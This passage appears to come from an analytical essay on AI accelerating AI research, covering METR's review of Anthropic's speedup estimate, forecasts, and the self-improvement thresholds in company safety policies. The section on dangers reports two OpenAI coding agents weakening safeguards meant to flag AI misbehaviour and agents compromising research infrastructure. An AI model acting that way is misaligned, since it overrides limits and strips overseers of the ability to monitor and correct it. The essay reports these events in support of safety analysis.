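The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

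A faster pace does not show that AI caused the speedup. METR is confident that growth in training compute was not the reason, but a new training method is a more serious alternative explanation. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the original index, found that scores rose two to three times as fast among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as among earlier models. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, partway through METR's earlier period, so part of the difference in pace may come from comparing a mixture of old and new methods with a year of only new ones.

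METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public can't check its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

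1. Capability depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms. If compute grew no faster than before and overall progress doubled, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so the labor supply must have grown 4- to 9-fold.
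3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about 10-fold.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a 12-fold increase, which fits. But the second step is sensitive to the assumed weights of labor and experiments. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labor has to grow 6.3-fold if the two have equal weight, but only 3.7-fold if labor has a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3.

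A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep its coding agents. If either trade would leave a team no worse off, Cotra's model with equal weights implies that its agents speed up its work by 1.2 to 1.3 times. People answer hypothetical questions poorly, and the two companies may differ, but the gap between 1.3 and Cotra's 2 to 3 means the size of the effect is still uncertain.

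Even a true doubling would not establish that ℛ is above 1, because a laboratory could double its speed once and then continue at that pace. Establishing it would require a series of development cycles in which each new model speeds up work on the next by more than the previous model did. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The finding makes continued acceleration more plausible but does not show that it has begun to sustain itself.

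### What research agents can do alone

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel to its September report, tracks how often agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% at writing code to run finished models.

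Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so they may have learned to pick ones that agents do well. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in ability. A project also consists of many tasks. If an agent had an independent 46% chance of finishing each of five tasks without help, it would finish all five about 2% of the time.

Agents may find it harder to choose what to do next than to do it. In the September report, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The shadow evaluations of August 2026, which Salvaggio cites, tested the whole process using unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Their main weakness was deciding when to change course.

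These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because an agent can complete half of the short tasks a researcher gives it and still be unable to decide which tasks would answer an open question. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

Anthropic has measured judgment more narrowly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time.

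Agents have done better on open questions with a clear score. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the strong model performs under the weak supervisor and how well it performs when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work for about $18,000. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen both the problem and the score.

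Anthropic argues that good judgment may not be necessary for acceleration, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only have to choose the direction, each of them can direct far more work than before. That is a good reason to expect faster research, but not an intelligence explosion. As long as people set the direction, the time they take to do it limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

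### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every author now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

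Cotra goes furthest, pointing out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, and how quickly. If research doubled in speed after one year, and each further doubling took half as long as the last, the speed would in theory become infinite one year later. If each doubling took a year, research would be 8 times as fast after three years. If the speed doubled only once, research would still be twice as fast at that point.

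For slower timelines, Burtsev cites two large surveys. In 2023, AI researchers put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A later panel of 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a quarter expecting it by 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The surveys and the recent forecasts are about different events, which explains part of the gap between their dates. An automated AI researcher might also come years before AI that can do every other job.

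Salvaggio expects self-improvement loops to stall without outside input. But a company's loop constantly receives new data, experimental results and customer complaints. His objection would be decisive only if human judgment could not be automated, and Anthropic's 64% figure is early evidence that part of it can be.

Events have so far gone faster than many expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But the agreement among forecasts of short timelines is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same measurements from one company. If those measurements are misleading, all of those forecasts will be wrong.

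### Why fast change is dangerous without an explosion

Oversight can fall behind as soon as development speeds up, whether or not ℛ ever exceeds 1. A laboratory that builds a new model every six months and needs six weeks to test it for dangerous behavior has the results long before the next model is ready. If the laboratory starts building a model every month, each one will have helped to build its successor before its own tests are finished.

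Small faults may also pass from one model to the next. Self-improving agents have already become less cautious, both from training on their own data and from notes about ordinary work. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A fault that makes a model worse at noticing faults would be especially hard to remove, because the model would also be worse at helping to check its successor.

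The first signs of this problem have appeared. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior by AI. Outsiders can also fall behind in what they know about a company's progress. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speedup from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the report added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

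Faster research could also help with safety. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will work on alignment. Its staff's measured contributions to safety work grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and the agents that worked on weak supervision were doing safety research. But OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

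A laboratory can slow down, but restricting work on one model may do little to slow the laboratory as a whole. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, and the computing power used for that kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

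### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

Several companies have said in advance how much self-improvement would require stronger safeguards. Cotra describes the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 each have two:

| Policy | Threshold | Could a test lasting days show it? |
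|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress runs, or will soon run, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | No, it needs months of data on the whole company and evidence of the cause |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Partly, by comparing agents with engineers on the same work |
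| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Partly for the agent, not for the pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | No, for the same reasons as with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Only in part, since a team's projects last for months |

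Some of the thresholds describe what an AI can do, and a long test can provide evidence about those. An agent that repeatedly beat expert teams on week-long research projects, for example, would be a strong warning that OpenAI's "Critical" level was near. The other thresholds describe how fast a company is progressing. The coding agent in the seven-day test could win every comparison without changing the pace of any AI laboratory, and a laboratory could double its pace with agents that never edit themselves.

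The most immediate dispute is over Anthropic's threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

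No available measurement can settle whether the pace has passed 2. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline matters too, because METR's earlier period includes months when AI was already writing some of the code, whereas the policy refers to the fastest pace before AI wrote any. A company that waits for clear proof that it has passed such a threshold will probably find out long afterward.
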